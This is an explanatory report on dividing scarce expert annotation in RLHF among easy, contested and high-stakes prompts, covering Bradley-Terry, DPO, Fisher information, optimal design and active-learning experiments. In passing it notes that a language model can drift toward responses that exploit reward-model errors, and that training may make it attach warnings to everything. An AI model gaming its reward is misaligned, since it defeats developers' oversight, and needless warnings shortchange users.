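# How to divide scarce expert annotation between easy, contested and high-stakes prompts

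## What an expert label buys and the ways to spend it

Large language models first learn to predict the next word in an enormous corpus of text. With that training alone, they are liable to reproduce false, abusive or dangerous material from the corpus, so developers train them further on human judgements of their answers. The judgement is usually a comparison, in which an annotator sees a prompt (what a user asks the model) with two candidate responses and picks the better one. Training a model on these judgements is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

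Picking the better of two answers about a drug interaction or an indemnity clause takes an expert annotator, someone with training in the field, while almost anyone can pick the better of two pancake recipes. Such experts are few and expensive. A developer who can pay for a few thousand of their judgements may have millions of prompts to choose from. The developer could use the judgements on prompts where annotators or models disagree, on rare prompts where a bad answer does serious harm, or broadly across everything users ask.

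### From one comparison to a changed model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) takes its running example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's feedback on many models. The prompt asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One response, from an older Google model, is just the name Jacob Zuma. The other, from OpenAI's GPT-4, names Cyril Ramaphosa, warns that political positions change and suggests checking a recent source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer. The label records only that choice, not whether the annotator made it because of the name, the warning or the length.

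Where several annotators have judged the same pair, developers first combine their picks, for instance by majority vote, a step that Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, lists separately because it involves a choice of its own. They then train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, a score for how good the response is. Nobody ever observes the true score. The link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. If r_A and r_B are the scores of responses A and B, then

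P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose the reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer 2.0 and the Zuma answer 1.0. The reward gap is 1.0, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the probability is 1/1.37, or 73%. A gap of zero gives 50% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap matters, so scores of 12 and 11 would also give 73%.

Training adjusts the scores to make the observed picks more probable, and the adjustment is larger when a pick is more surprising. If the annotator chooses the Ramaphosa answer, to which the model had assigned probability 0.73, the label increases the score gap with a gradient of 0.27. If the annotator chooses Zuma instead, the gradient is 0.73 in the other direction. The adjustment is just as large if the annotator made that surprising pick by mistake.

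In the last step, the language model writes responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to where it started because otherwise, as Liu and colleagues explain, it can drift towards responses that exploit mistakes in the reward model. After many comparisons like the one from PRISM, the language model should name the right president more often, but it may also attach warnings to everything.

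Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. It scores a response by how much training has raised the language model's probability of producing it, relative to the starting model. The reward gap becomes β × [ln(p_A / p_A,start) − ln(p_B / p_B,start)], where the developer sets the constant β. If β is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of A and halved that of B, the gap is 0.1 × 1.39, or about 0.14, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts to a 53% chance that an annotator prefers A. Training then continues on the same principle as before. In their standard forms, both methods make the strong assumption that all annotators share one set of scores, even when they disagree.

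### Experts and their substitutes

Recruiters advertise up to $400 an hour for attorneys willing to train models, $170 for condensed matter physicists and $120 for software engineers, according to a Bloomberg report cited in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor, a start-up that sells training data, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. Smaller teams find experts harder to afford. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects, and seven described limits such as cost and time that kept them from using experts regularly.

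The cost of an expert comparison depends heavily on what the expert has to read. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 practising lawyers judge model-written answers to 30 legal tasks. The median comparison took 1.92 minutes, against 4.73 for scoring one answer on a rubric. The study values the lawyers' time at $125 or $1,000 an hour, depending on where they were recruited, so the median comparison cost about $4 or $32. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) report that a single comparison in *GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work products such as spreadsheets and legal briefs, took an expert more than an hour on average. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives the grading time as 109 minutes, which would cost about $227 at $125 an hour.

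A quick expert label can also be shallow. The lawyers' picks matched the majority pick of their colleagues 66% of the time. Yang and colleagues also had lawyers judge pairs after reversing which answer was longer, and estimated that about two thirds of the lawyers' preference for the better answers was associated with length. Length and quality may well go together in law, but a developer paying for legal judgement would want to know how much the labels reflect a preference for long answers.

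Crowd workers, recruited online without domain training, cost much less than experts. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, estimate about $1.30 per crowd-labelled comparison. Simpler labels cost less. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), each human label on whether a comment was hate speech cost about 8 cents, and a label from a language model cost a tenth of a cent. A model that labels in place of a person is called an AI judge. In Banerjee and colleagues' setup, a whole comparison cost 1 to 2 cents when a model wrote the prompt and both responses and an AI judge chose between them.

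Cheap automated labels can agree with experts nearly as often as experts agree with each other. GDPval's automated grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. In *PRBench* (2025), where judges marked whether answers to professional questions met expert-written criteria, two of three AI judges agreed with experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another. Agreement was weaker in the legal data, where OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and the lawyers both ranked three grades of answer through comparisons, and the average correlation between their rankings was only 0.375. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) notes that AI judges can be sensitive to which response comes first and prefer their own text, and that a highly consistent judge can still disagree with people.

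Banerjee and colleagues also tested how the price difference affects trained models. They trained three small open models on human and AI-generated data bought with equal budgets, then measured how often each model's answers beat a reference answer. At every matched budget up to $1,000, AI-generated data did as well or better. Human data on general helpfulness caught up only at $13,000, and then for only two of the three models. On summarization it never caught up. An AI judge picked the winners, which may favour models trained on AI labels, and neither task required professional expertise. The result is still a reason for caution about sending experts to ordinary prompts. A lawyer's comparison at $4 costs as much as roughly 400 AI-labelled ones, so it is worth buying only if the model learns something from it that it would not learn from those 400.

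### Four decisions in one budget

Suppose a developer has $10,000 and pays $4 a label, which buys 2,500 labels. The developer has to choose both the prompts and the pair of responses to compare for each one, and the pair can matter as much as the prompt. If the prompt asks who the president of South Africa is, an annotator who follows the news can easily choose between "Zuma" and "Ramaphosa". If both responses are correct but only one includes a warning, the choice becomes a matter of taste.

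The developer also has to choose how many ratings to collect for each pair. The same 2,500 ratings can cover 2,500 pairs once or 500 pairs five times. Repeated ratings reveal disagreement among people, so a developer who plans to send experts wherever annotators disagree must first pay for repeated ratings. Some developers instead use model uncertainty, the uncertainty in the model's prediction for a comparison, as a proxy for disagreement. It costs less to measure, but it can be low where people disagree and high where they agree.

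The remaining decision is who should label each item. Active learning, which studies how to use a model's current state to choose what to label next, long assumed that every item has one true label, that the annotator always supplies it, and that all labels cost the same. In *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*, Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025) argue that these assumptions often fail for language tasks, and they treat the choice of annotator as a separate step. Liu and colleagues go further and describe methods that choose the comparison and the annotator together, since a question can be worth asking only if a physician answers it.

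Price differences complicate this last decision, because a budget spent mostly on experts can still produce a dataset in which expert labels are a small minority. Banerjee and colleagues calculate that when a human comparison costs 130 times as much as a synthetic one, a budget that spends 90% on human comparisons still buys about 14 synthetic comparisons for each human one. With a $4 expert label in place of the $1.30 crowd label, the same split buys more than 40 synthetic comparisons for each expert one.

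### What makes a prompt contested

A contested prompt here is one that qualified annotators label differently, for whatever reason. The reason matters because more labels help with some kinds of disagreement and not others. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) divides disagreement into noise, which comes from mistakes and unclear guidelines, and signal, which comes from annotators' beliefs and experience. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) sorts it by whether the cause lies in the data, the task or the annotator, and adds that these causes interact. Four cases are worth distinguishing when deciding where to spend money.

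The least interesting kind of disagreement is a near-tie. For example, a user asks for ten miles in kilometres, and one response says "16.1 km" while the other says "about 16.1 kilometres". Annotators split because the two responses are about equally good. With more labels, the developer can confirm that the split is close to even, but it takes about 2,400 ratings to bring the margin of error down to two percentage points, and the developer learns only that either response would have been fine.

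An underspecified prompt is different because the responses may differ enormously. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) give the example "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program). One response describes itself as a robust and scalable server, while the other prints a command prompt and waits for input. Both readings are reasonable. More labels measure how many people favour each reading, which may help in choosing a default, but they cannot show what this user meant. Harvey and colleagues recommend repairing or dropping any item that lacks the information needed to label it. Here that means rewriting the prompt or training the model to ask for clarification.

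Some annotators understand the prompt in the same way but want different things. In another example from Zhang and colleagues, the user asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response rejects physical discipline altogether and the other starts listing methods. More labels from a representative group would show how opinion divides, but neither those labels nor expertise would settle who is right. Coyne distinguishes annotators who supply evidence about a fact from annotators whose judgement has authority because they represent a population. A veterinarian's label is better evidence on whether a method injures a dog, but it carries no extra weight on whether striking a dog is ever acceptable.

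That leaves plain error, where more labels can find a right answer. Zhang and colleagues include a number theory prompt about finding a generator of a multiplicative group, and one response recommends the Sieve of Eratosthenes. The sieve finds prime numbers, so the response is wrong, but it sounds plausible and an annotator without the mathematics could easily prefer it. If each annotator is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right 90% of the time. If the mistake is tempting and each annotator is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35% of the time, and adding more of the same annotators makes it worse. Here one mathematician is more useful than any number of crowd workers. Zhang and colleagues found that error accounted for a minority of the disagreement in real data.

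### Three policies

The first policy is to send experts to contested prompts. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if the reward model correctly gives one response a 99% chance of winning, an expert who confirms it produces a gradient of magnitude 0.01 on the reward gap. At even odds the magnitude is 0.5, whichever response the expert prefers. Liu and colleagues likewise state that comparisons with nearly certain outcomes contribute little information. Disagreement among cheap annotators is also a sign that the cheap label may be wrong, in which case an expert can correct it.

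A developer might instead put high-stakes prompts first, those on which a bad response can do serious harm, even if annotators and models all appear to agree on them. Rare prompts can account for much of the expected harm. Suppose one prompt in a thousand concerns a dangerous drug dose, and a bad answer there does a thousand times the damage of a bad answer elsewhere. If error rates are equal, those few prompts carry about as much expected harm as all the others together, yet a random sample of 2,500 prompts will contain only two or three of them.

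Advocates of broad coverage would spread the labels across the full range of prompts and responses that occur in use. A reward model must score many responses that no annotator has seen, and reinforcement learning will push the language model towards any that are scored too highly. Nobody knows beforehand which responses those will be. Labelling a random sample from real use finds them about as often as users encounter them, and also gives the developer an unbiased estimate of how often the model fails. A rule that selects prompts using a signal from the model, such as its uncertainty, will miss the kinds of prompt on which the model is confidently wrong.

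## What statistical theory says one more label is worth

All three policies rest on a claim about what an extra label adds. In the statistical theory of experimental design, that depends on the developer's goal. A developer may want to measure a reward gap, choose the better of two responses, estimate how much harm a model does, or train a reward model that works on responses nobody has labelled, and the best prompt to label next can differ between these goals.

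### The information in one comparison

Take one pair of responses with reward gap g, and let p be the Bradley-Terry probability that an annotator picks response A. Let y be 1 if the annotator picks A and 0 otherwise. The log-probability of the label is y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p), and its slope with respect to g is y − p, the same gradient that adjusts the scores in training. The slope is 1 − p with probability p, and −p with probability 1 − p. Its average is zero and its average square is

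p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

Statisticians call this the Fisher information of the label about the gap g. Information from independent labels adds up, so after n labels the standard error of the estimate of g is about 1/√(n p(1 − p)). The information per label is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.0475 at p = 0.95, so a label on a toss-up is about five times as informative. After 100 labels, the standard error is 0.20 for the toss-up and 0.46 for the lopsided pair.

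Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *On the Relationship between Data Efficiency and Error for Uncertainty Sampling*, used the same quantity to work out how much labeling active learning can save. They studied logistic regression, which the Bradley-Terry model reduces to when rewards are weighted sums of known features. They compared random sampling with uncertainty sampling, which labels the items whose predicted probability is closest to 50%.

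Their argument assumes a well-calibrated model that gives an outcome probability p and so errs with probability e, the smaller of p and 1 − p. A label on that item carries information p(1 − p), which equals e(1 − e) and lies between e/2 and e. On average, a label on a random item therefore carries between half the model's error rate and the full rate, while a label on a toss-up (p = 1/2) carries 1/4. One toss-up label thus replaces between 1/(4 × error) and 1/(2 × error) random labels. The result assumes many labels and a symmetric spread of items, but the savings measured on 21 ordinary datasets also correlated with the inverse of the error, at 0.79.

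If the best possible model errs on 5% of comparisons, one label on a toss-up is worth five to ten labels on random comparisons. In the legal comparisons of Yang and colleagues, lawyers matched the majority pick only 66% of the time. If the best possible model had a similar error rate, 34%, a label on a toss-up would be worth at most 1.5 random labels. Sending experts to contested prompts therefore saves the most labels when those prompts are rare, because when they are common, a random sample already consists largely of toss-ups.

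### What a label is worth to a decision

A 55% chance that annotators prefer A corresponds to a reward gap of 0.20, and a 95% chance to a gap of 2.94. If rewards measure quality, favouring the worse response therefore loses about 15 times as much quality on the 95% pair as on the 55% pair. A 97.5% chance that the majority prefers A requires about 380 labels from independent annotators on the 55% pair, but at most three on the 95% pair. Each label on the 55% pair gives more information about the size of the gap, but the gap is so close to zero that it is still hard to tell which response has the higher reward.

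In decision theory, a label is worth the chance that it changes a decision, multiplied by the average loss avoided when it does. Suppose a model assigns a 90% probability that answer A to a question about a drug dose is the safe one. A wrong choice causes 50 units of harm, and a physician picks the safe answer 95% of the time. The physician will disagree with the model 14% of the time and be right in 68% of those cases. Switching to the physician's answer whenever they disagree cuts the error rate from 10% to 5%, so the label is worth 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 units of harm avoided.

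Suppose two pancake recipes are nearly tied. The model gives each a 50% chance of being better, a wrong choice means a loss of 1 unit, and an annotator picks the better recipe 55% of the time. Following the annotator cuts the error rate from 50% to 45%, which is also a drop of five percentage points but is worth only 0.05 units. The label on the drug dose is worth 50 times as much, although the model was far more confident about the dose.

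The value of several labels together can differ from the sum of their separate values. If the physician were right only 85% of the time, answer A would still be the better choice even if the physician chose B, with a 61% chance of being safe. One label could not change the decision and would be worth nothing. If two independent physicians both chose B, B would be 78% likely to be safe and the developer should switch to B. A developer who bought labels one at a time based on each label's own expected value would never buy the first. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* that repeatedly picking the best single label need not give the best set of labels for a whole budget.

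Most active learning methods maximise information anyway. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) give the practical reasons in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*: expected losses take a lot of computation, and a developer may not know in advance which losses will matter or which inputs will occur. A compromise is to target uncertainty about the decision itself. In the experiments of *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025), active learning benefited most from a measure of whether plausible models disagreed about the most likely label. This measure ignores disagreements over exact probabilities that don't change that label, but it still doesn't account for the stakes.

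### Near-ties that pay and near-ties that do not

A near-tie can be worth labelling because the label can improve predictions on other prompts. For example, a reward model might score responses on accuracy and caution. For a question about a mild headache, one response is more accurate and the other more cautious, and the model predicts a 50% split. Either response would be acceptable, but the label is evidence about how much accuracy people will give up for caution. The same trade-off occurs on thousands of other prompts, including some about drug doses.

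The choice between "16.1 km" and "about 16.1 kilometres" also has a predicted split of 50%, but the responses hardly differ, so the label gives almost no information about other comparisons. If z is the list of feature differences between two responses, the information in a label about the feature weights is p(1 − p) z zᵀ, a matrix whose entries grow with the differences. A good comparison therefore needs both an uncertain outcome and responses that differ. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) illustrates the need for an uncertain outcome with chess, where a game between a world champion and a beginner reveals little about the strength of either.

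For learning, then, a label's value depends on how much it reduces the retrained model's error across all the inputs it will receive. Paplhám and colleagues show how far this can differ from the model's error on the item itself. They used image datasets in which several people had labelled each picture, so they could calculate the model's avoidable error on every picture more exactly than any developer could in practice. Even so, labelling the pictures with the most avoidable error did about as well as random choice, or worse, on a suite of classification datasets, though it helped in estimating age from faces.

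Houlsby and colleagues measure how much information a label would add by taking the uncertainty of the plausible models' average prediction and subtracting the average uncertainty of their individual predictions. Suppose half the plausible reward models give response A a 95% chance of being preferred and the other half give it 5%. The average prediction is 50%, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, but each model on its own has only 0.29 bits. A label is therefore worth 0.71 bits, because it will strongly favour one half of the models over the other. If all the models instead predict the same stable split of opinion, another label adds nothing, because the average prediction is exactly as uncertain as each model's.

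Suppose 1,000 people have compared two answers about disciplining a pet, and 55% preferred the one that rejects physical discipline. Every plausible model then predicts about 55%. The next person's pick is almost as unpredictable as a coin toss (0.99 bits), but each model's prediction is just as uncertain, so the difference between the models' combined uncertainty and their average individual uncertainty is close to zero. The next label would add 0.25 to the roughly 248 units of Fisher information the developer already has, reducing the standard error of the gap from 0.0636 to 0.0635.

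Uncertainty sampling cannot distinguish these cases, because it uses only how close the prediction is to 50%. The measure from Houlsby and colleagues can in principle, but it depends on a good estimate of which models remain plausible. *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026) tested this measure on emotion labelling, a task on which people often disagree. The measure's performance collapsed, while uncertainty sampling and random selection stayed stable.

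### Dividing a budget among groups of prompts

A developer who can sort prompts into groups can plan the whole budget at once. Let the goal be to estimate the average harm a model does, and let each label record whether an annotator rejects the model's preferred response. For each group h, define:

- w_h, the group's share of traffic
- s_h, the stakes, meaning the harm from a bad response relative to an ordinary prompt
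- σ_h, the standard deviation of a single label
- c_h, the cost of a label
- n_h, the number of labels to buy

Average harm is the sum over groups of w_h s_h times the rejection rate, and the variance of its estimate is the sum of (w_h s_h σ_h)² / n_h. One more label in group h reduces that variance by about (w_h s_h σ_h)² / n_h². The budget is in balance when the last dollar achieves the same reduction in every group, which means that (w_h s_h σ_h)² / (n_h² c_h) must be equal across groups. Solving for n_h gives

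n_h ∝ w_h s_h σ_h / √c_h

This is Neyman allocation, after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who developed it in 1934, with the stakes added here. If annotators accept the model's choice with probability a, which the table calls agreement, then σ_h is √(a(1 − a)). With equal costs, two mixes of traffic give these allocations:

| Group | Stakes | Agreement | σ | Share of labels, traffic 90/9/1% | Share of labels, traffic 60/39/1% |
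|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 0.95 | 0.22 | 47% | 26% |
| Contested | 1 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 11% | 39% |
| High-stakes | 50 | 0.85 | 0.36 | 43% | 35% |

In the 90/9/1% mix, high-stakes prompts get about 43 times their share of traffic and contested prompts only 1.2 times theirs. Disagreement has a limited effect because σ cannot exceed 0.5, while stakes have no upper limit. Of 2,500 labels, 1,064 would go to high-stakes prompts, compared with 25 if the developer allocated labels in proportion to traffic. The developer would need about 46,000 labels under proportional allocation to estimate average harm as precisely as with these 2,500.

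The stakes are also what the developer knows least about. If a bad high-stakes answer does 100 times the ordinary damage instead of 50, the high-stakes share of labels rises from 43% to 60%. Costs matter less because the allocation depends on their square root. If high-stakes prompts need a $4 expert label and the rest need only a $1.30 crowd label, the high-stakes share falls to 30% of labels but takes 57% of the money.

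All of this optimises an estimate of average loss rather than learning. The formula assigns labels to prompts with a stable 55/45 split because labels vary so much there, although those labels would tell the developer nothing that could improve the model. In the 90/9/1% mix, it also assigns almost half the budget to easy prompts, where the model may have little left to learn.

### Covering the differences between responses

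D-optimal design is the classical method for choosing which comparisons to label when learning a reward function. The developer picks comparisons that maximize the determinant of the sum of all the labels' information matrices. The feature weights that fit the data form an ellipsoid around the best estimate. This ellipsoid is long in the directions the labels have left uncertain, and its volume shrinks as the determinant grows.

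In the accuracy and caution example, suppose each comparison varies only one of the two features and every comparison is a toss-up. If all 100 labels go to accuracy, the information is 25 for accuracy and 0 for caution. The determinant is the product of the two, which is zero because the labels provide no information about the weight on caution. A 90/10 split gives a determinant of 22.5 × 2.5 ≈ 56, and an even split gives 12.5 × 12.5 ≈ 156.

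Under this criterion, an easy comparison can be worth more than a contested one. Suppose the developer has 25 units of information about accuracy and 0.5 about caution. Another toss-up comparison on accuracy adds 0.25 units and raises the determinant by 1%. A comparison on caution with a 95% predictable outcome adds only 0.0475 units, but it raises the determinant by 9.5% because the developer starts with so little information about caution.

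D-optimal design therefore provides a formal case for broad coverage, in the sense of spreading labels over the ways in which responses differ. A prompt's frequency in real use and its stakes have no effect on the result. A rare medical prompt gets labels only if its responses differ in unusual ways.

A language model's features are the thousands of numbers in its last internal layer. Training changes these features, but Shen and colleagues apply the design as if they were fixed. Liu and colleagues warn in their survey that researchers have not fully studied how good such approximations are. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (2024) extends optimal design from pairs to ranked lists of answers and proves limits on the resulting error, but it does not prove that its method is the best possible.

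### Choosing the annotator along with the comparison

The same mathematics can also help choose who supplies each label. In *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2024) give every annotator a rationality parameter β for each subject. The annotator picks A with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−βg)), so one with β = 0 is guessing, and one with a higher β follows the true reward more closely. The information in a label about the reward gap becomes β²p(1 − p). At each step, their algorithm estimates the reward function, requests a label from the available pair of comparison and annotator that would raise the determinant most, and updates the estimate. They prove that with enough labels this does at least as well, by the D-optimal criterion, as choosing only the comparisons or only the annotators.

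They also prove that the most rational annotator is not always the most informative. For example, an expert might have β = 2 and a crowd worker β = 1. On a near-tie with a gap of 0.2, the expert's label carries 0.96 units of information and the crowd worker's 0.25. At $4 and $1.30 a label, the expert costs about three times as much for nearly four times the information. On a lopsided pair with a gap of 3, the expert's label carries 0.010 units and the crowd worker's 0.045. The expert picks A 99.8% of the time and would do much the same if the gap were 5. The crowd worker picks B about 5% of the time, and that rate shows how large the gap is.

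The theorem shows that a less reliable annotator can help measure how much better one answer is than another when the better answer is obvious. For deciding which answer is better, an expert's label is stronger evidence, however large or small the difference in quality. Liu and colleagues take the theorem as a reason to include non-lawyers in judging legal answers, but it supports this only for the first purpose.

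The model also requires the developer to know each annotator's β or estimate it from past labels, and it does not allow β to be negative. It therefore can't represent an annotator who finds a wrong answer more convincing than the right one, as many people might with the Sieve of Eratosthenes in the number theory prompt. Such an annotator does worse than guessing on such prompts, and the algorithm would treat their picks as weak evidence for the wrong answer.

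### A guarantee that depends on the gaps

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that D-optimal design wastes labels on comparisons whose winner is already clear. Suppose the reward gap is estimated to be between 1 and 5 on a drug question, and between −0.3 and 0.5 on a tax question. The interval for the drug question is five times as wide, so a method based only on width would label that question next. But every value in that interval favours response A, while the interval for the tax question includes zero, so its winner is still unknown.

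Their greedy rule scores each comparison as half the width of its interval minus the size of its estimated gap. The drug question scores 2 − 3 = −1 and the tax question scores 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, so the tax question gets the label. This brings the theory closer to decision value, because a comparison stops getting labels once its winner is clear.

The greedy rule can save many labels. Zhao and Jun consider d comparisons that share no features, so a label on one gives no information about the others. One comparison has a small gap ε and the rest have a gap of 1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a rule based on width needs d/ε² labels, because it keeps labelling every comparison until it has settled the hardest, while the greedy rule needs d + 1/ε². With 100 comparisons and a smallest gap of 0.1, that is 10,000 labels against 200.

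A second, more elaborate algorithm is guaranteed to identify the preferred response in every pair with a probability the developer sets in advance. The number of labels it needs depends on the actual gaps, whereas earlier guarantees for active preference learning described the worst case and were no better when the comparisons were easy. The main term in that number comes from dividing the variance of each estimated gap by the square of the true gap, then allocating labels to make the largest of these ratios as small as possible. Zhao and Jun also prove a lower bound on the number of labels any equally reliable method needs. Apart from logarithmic factors, the algorithm's main term is within a constant factor of this bound. The constant is about 2.8 if no gap exceeds 3 and about 19 if gaps go up to 5.

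Coverage still matters in this approach. In a simulation with 60 clear comparisons and 40 near-ties, the near-ties all differed on the same feature. Pure uncertainty sampling concentrated on them, so its labels gave little information about the other features, and it did much worse than the other methods. On human preference data that Anthropic collected, labels chosen by the greedy rule predicted held-out picks better than labels chosen by five alternatives, including random sampling.

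The goal of getting every pair right is open to objection because it counts a pancake recipe as much as a drug dose. Most of the labels also go to the closest pairs, where a wrong choice matters least, because the number needed grows with 1/ε². A developer could ignore gaps too small to matter or weight pairs by their stakes, but the goal would then differ from the theorem's.

The guarantee also assumes that one true reward function lies behind all the labels, that the noise follows a known formula such as Bradley-Terry, and that no pair is exactly tied. Contested prompts can violate all three assumptions. If half the annotators favour response A with a reward gap of 2 and half favour B with the same gap, each person picks their favourite 88% of the time under Bradley-Terry, yet the pooled labels split 50/50. A single reward function can only represent this as an exact tie, so an algorithm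 that collects labels until it finds a winner will never stop. If 55% of annotators favour A instead, the pooled split is 54/46. With enough labels, the algorithm will select A as the correct answer for everyone, and a different pool of annotators could reverse the result.

The same assumption limits the active learning method in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026). The researchers ran their main experiments on simulated labels, all generated from one true reward. They suggested that their crowd workers' labels may mix several distinct patterns of preference, which the algorithms they tested may struggle to capture. They left the case of several annotators to future work.

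## Experiments that choose what to label: uncertainty against random sampling

In theory, one well-chosen label can be as useful as several random ones. To test this, researchers train two copies of a model on the same number of labels, one on items that a selection rule picks and the other on random items, and compare the results. Random sampling is harder to beat than it sounds, because it takes no extra work and covers every kind of prompt about as often as that kind occurs in the pool.

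### The loop and its rules

Active learning runs in a loop. The researcher labels a small random seed set and trains a model on it. The model then scores every item in a large unlabelled pool, annotators label the highest-scoring items, and the researcher retrains the model on everything labelled so far. These steps repeat until the budget runs out. Most experiments replace live annotators with either an existing dataset, whose labels the researchers hide until the items are selected, or an AI judge that labels items as the loop runs.

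An uncertainty rule picks the items with predictions closest to 50%. A committee rule trains several models and picks the items on which they disagree. Suppose five reward models each vote for the best of several responses to a prompt. Vote entropy measures their disagreement as −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of votes each response receives. It is 0 if all five models agree and 0.95 if the votes split three, one and one.

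A diversity rule picks items unlike those already labelled, without using the model's predictions. Core-set selection, for example, places every item in a space where similar items lie close together, then chooses which to label so that no unlabelled item is far from a labelled one.

All of these rules can choose either the prompts or the pair of responses to compare for a given prompt. Most experiments on language models have used the rules only to choose the pair, so the results give developers limited guidance on which prompts to send to experts.

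### Outliers and small budgets

Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021) report in *Mind Your Outliers!* that active learning had earlier cut the number of labels needed to about a tenth on tasks such as sorting texts by topic and recognising objects in photographs. They found no such gain in visual question answering, where a model answers questions about a picture. They tested eight selection methods with five models on four datasets, and the methods generally did no better than random sampling and sometimes did worse.

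The methods kept choosing questions that the models could not learn to answer. "What does the symbol on the blanket mean?" requires knowledge from outside the picture, and "What is on the shelf?" can have several correct answers. A model stays uncertain about such questions however many labelled examples it sees, so an uncertainty rule keeps selecting them. A committee rule should in principle avoid them, since its members can agree that an answer is unpredictable, but the committee rule in the experiment kept selecting them too. When Karamcheti and colleagues removed these questions from the pool, active learning became much more efficient. A prompt like "Pretend you are a postgresql server" could use up experts' time in the same way.

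The best rule may also depend on the size of the budget. *Active Learning on a Budget* (Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall, 2022) illustrates this with a pool in which 80% of items are easy to learn and 20% are hard. After m hundred randomly sampled labels, the error is e^(−0.8m) on easy items and e^(−0.02m) on hard ones. Another label then reduces the overall error at a rate of 0.8 × e^(−0.8m) on an easy item and 0.02 × e^(−0.02m) on a hard one. At the start, labeling an easy item reduces the error 40 times as fast as labeling a hard one. The two rates are equal at about 470 labels, and by 600 labeling a hard item reduces the error nearly three times as fast.

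A model trained on few labels also estimates uncertainty badly. For small budgets, Hacohen and colleagues therefore group similar items into clusters and label the most typical item in each. On a standard set of photographs with ten kinds of object, ten labels chosen this way gave 93.2% accuracy, which they report as a 39.4% improvement over random selection. The model also learned from the unlabelled photographs.

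To find out whether a project should favor typical or atypical items, *How to Select Which Active Learning Strategy is Best Suited* (2023) proposes testing a rule for each against random sampling, then choosing the strategy from the results. The answer is not obvious for a language model, because a budget of 2,500 expert comparisons is tiny beside millions of possible prompts, but the model has already learned a great deal before it is trained on the first comparison.

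### Random choice in online DPO

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested active selection in online DPO. In this method, the model in training writes the responses, a judge labels pairs of them, and training continues on those labels. The selection rule first ranks prompts by entropy, estimated as the average of −ln p over several of the model's responses, where p is the probability the model gave to the whole response. From the highest-entropy prompts, it then takes the pairs with the largest reward gap under the current model.

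Oddly, the rule selects prompts where the model is unsure what to write, then comparisons where it is sure which response is better. Entropy is also a poor guide to error. A request for a poem has thousands of good answers, so the model will spread its probability widely even if it writes good poems. Longer responses also have lower probabilities simply because they contain more words.

Oh and colleagues trained four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. They took 10,000 examples each from Anthropic's harmlessness data, Anthropic's helpfulness data and UltraFeedback, a public collection of general instructions. The judges ranged from DeBERTa, a small, weak reward model, to OpenAI's GPT-5. They ran each setting three times. The main measure was the win-rate, which is how often the judge preferred the trained model's response to the starting model's.

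Random sampling had a higher average win-rate than active selection in 17 of 27 combinations of dataset, judge and model, and a lower one in the other 10, but many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. Random sampling was ahead in all six combinations that used judges from the GPT-5 family. On UltraFeedback with the full GPT-5 as judge, its win-rate was 54.7%, compared with 49.0% for active selection, which did slightly worse than no training.

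Active selection also took about 20 times as long as random choice, at 181 seconds instead of 9 for one cycle of generating, selecting and training. Oh and colleagues treat this as a strong reason against active selection. It is one when labels cost a cent, but it matters much less for expert labels. If the GPU costs $4 an hour, the extra 172 seconds cost 19 cents, about a twentieth of the $4 price of one comparison by a lawyer.

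Active selection did clearly help when Gemma-2B, a small Google model, was trained for harmlessness. Under DeBERTa, random choice reduced the model's accuracy on standard benchmarks by an average of 12.4 percentage points, while active selection reduced it by 0.4. Under Beaver-7B, a reward model for safety, the average loss was 9.6 points with random choice, while accuracy barely changed with active selection. Individual runs differed widely from these averages because some collapsed and others did not. Active selection did not prevent losses on UltraFeedback with a stronger reward model as judge, where Gemma-2B and a small Qwen model each lost more than 9 points on average under both methods.

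Oh and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model needs so little steering that almost any pair of its own responses is useful. If that is right, larger models should gain even less from selection, but the study tested none above 7 billion parameters. It also tested only one selection rule, which chose prompts and pairs together, so the experiment cannot show which choice failed. Given this result, a developer should not expect entropy to find the prompts where an expert would help most.

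### Pairs with a large gap in quality

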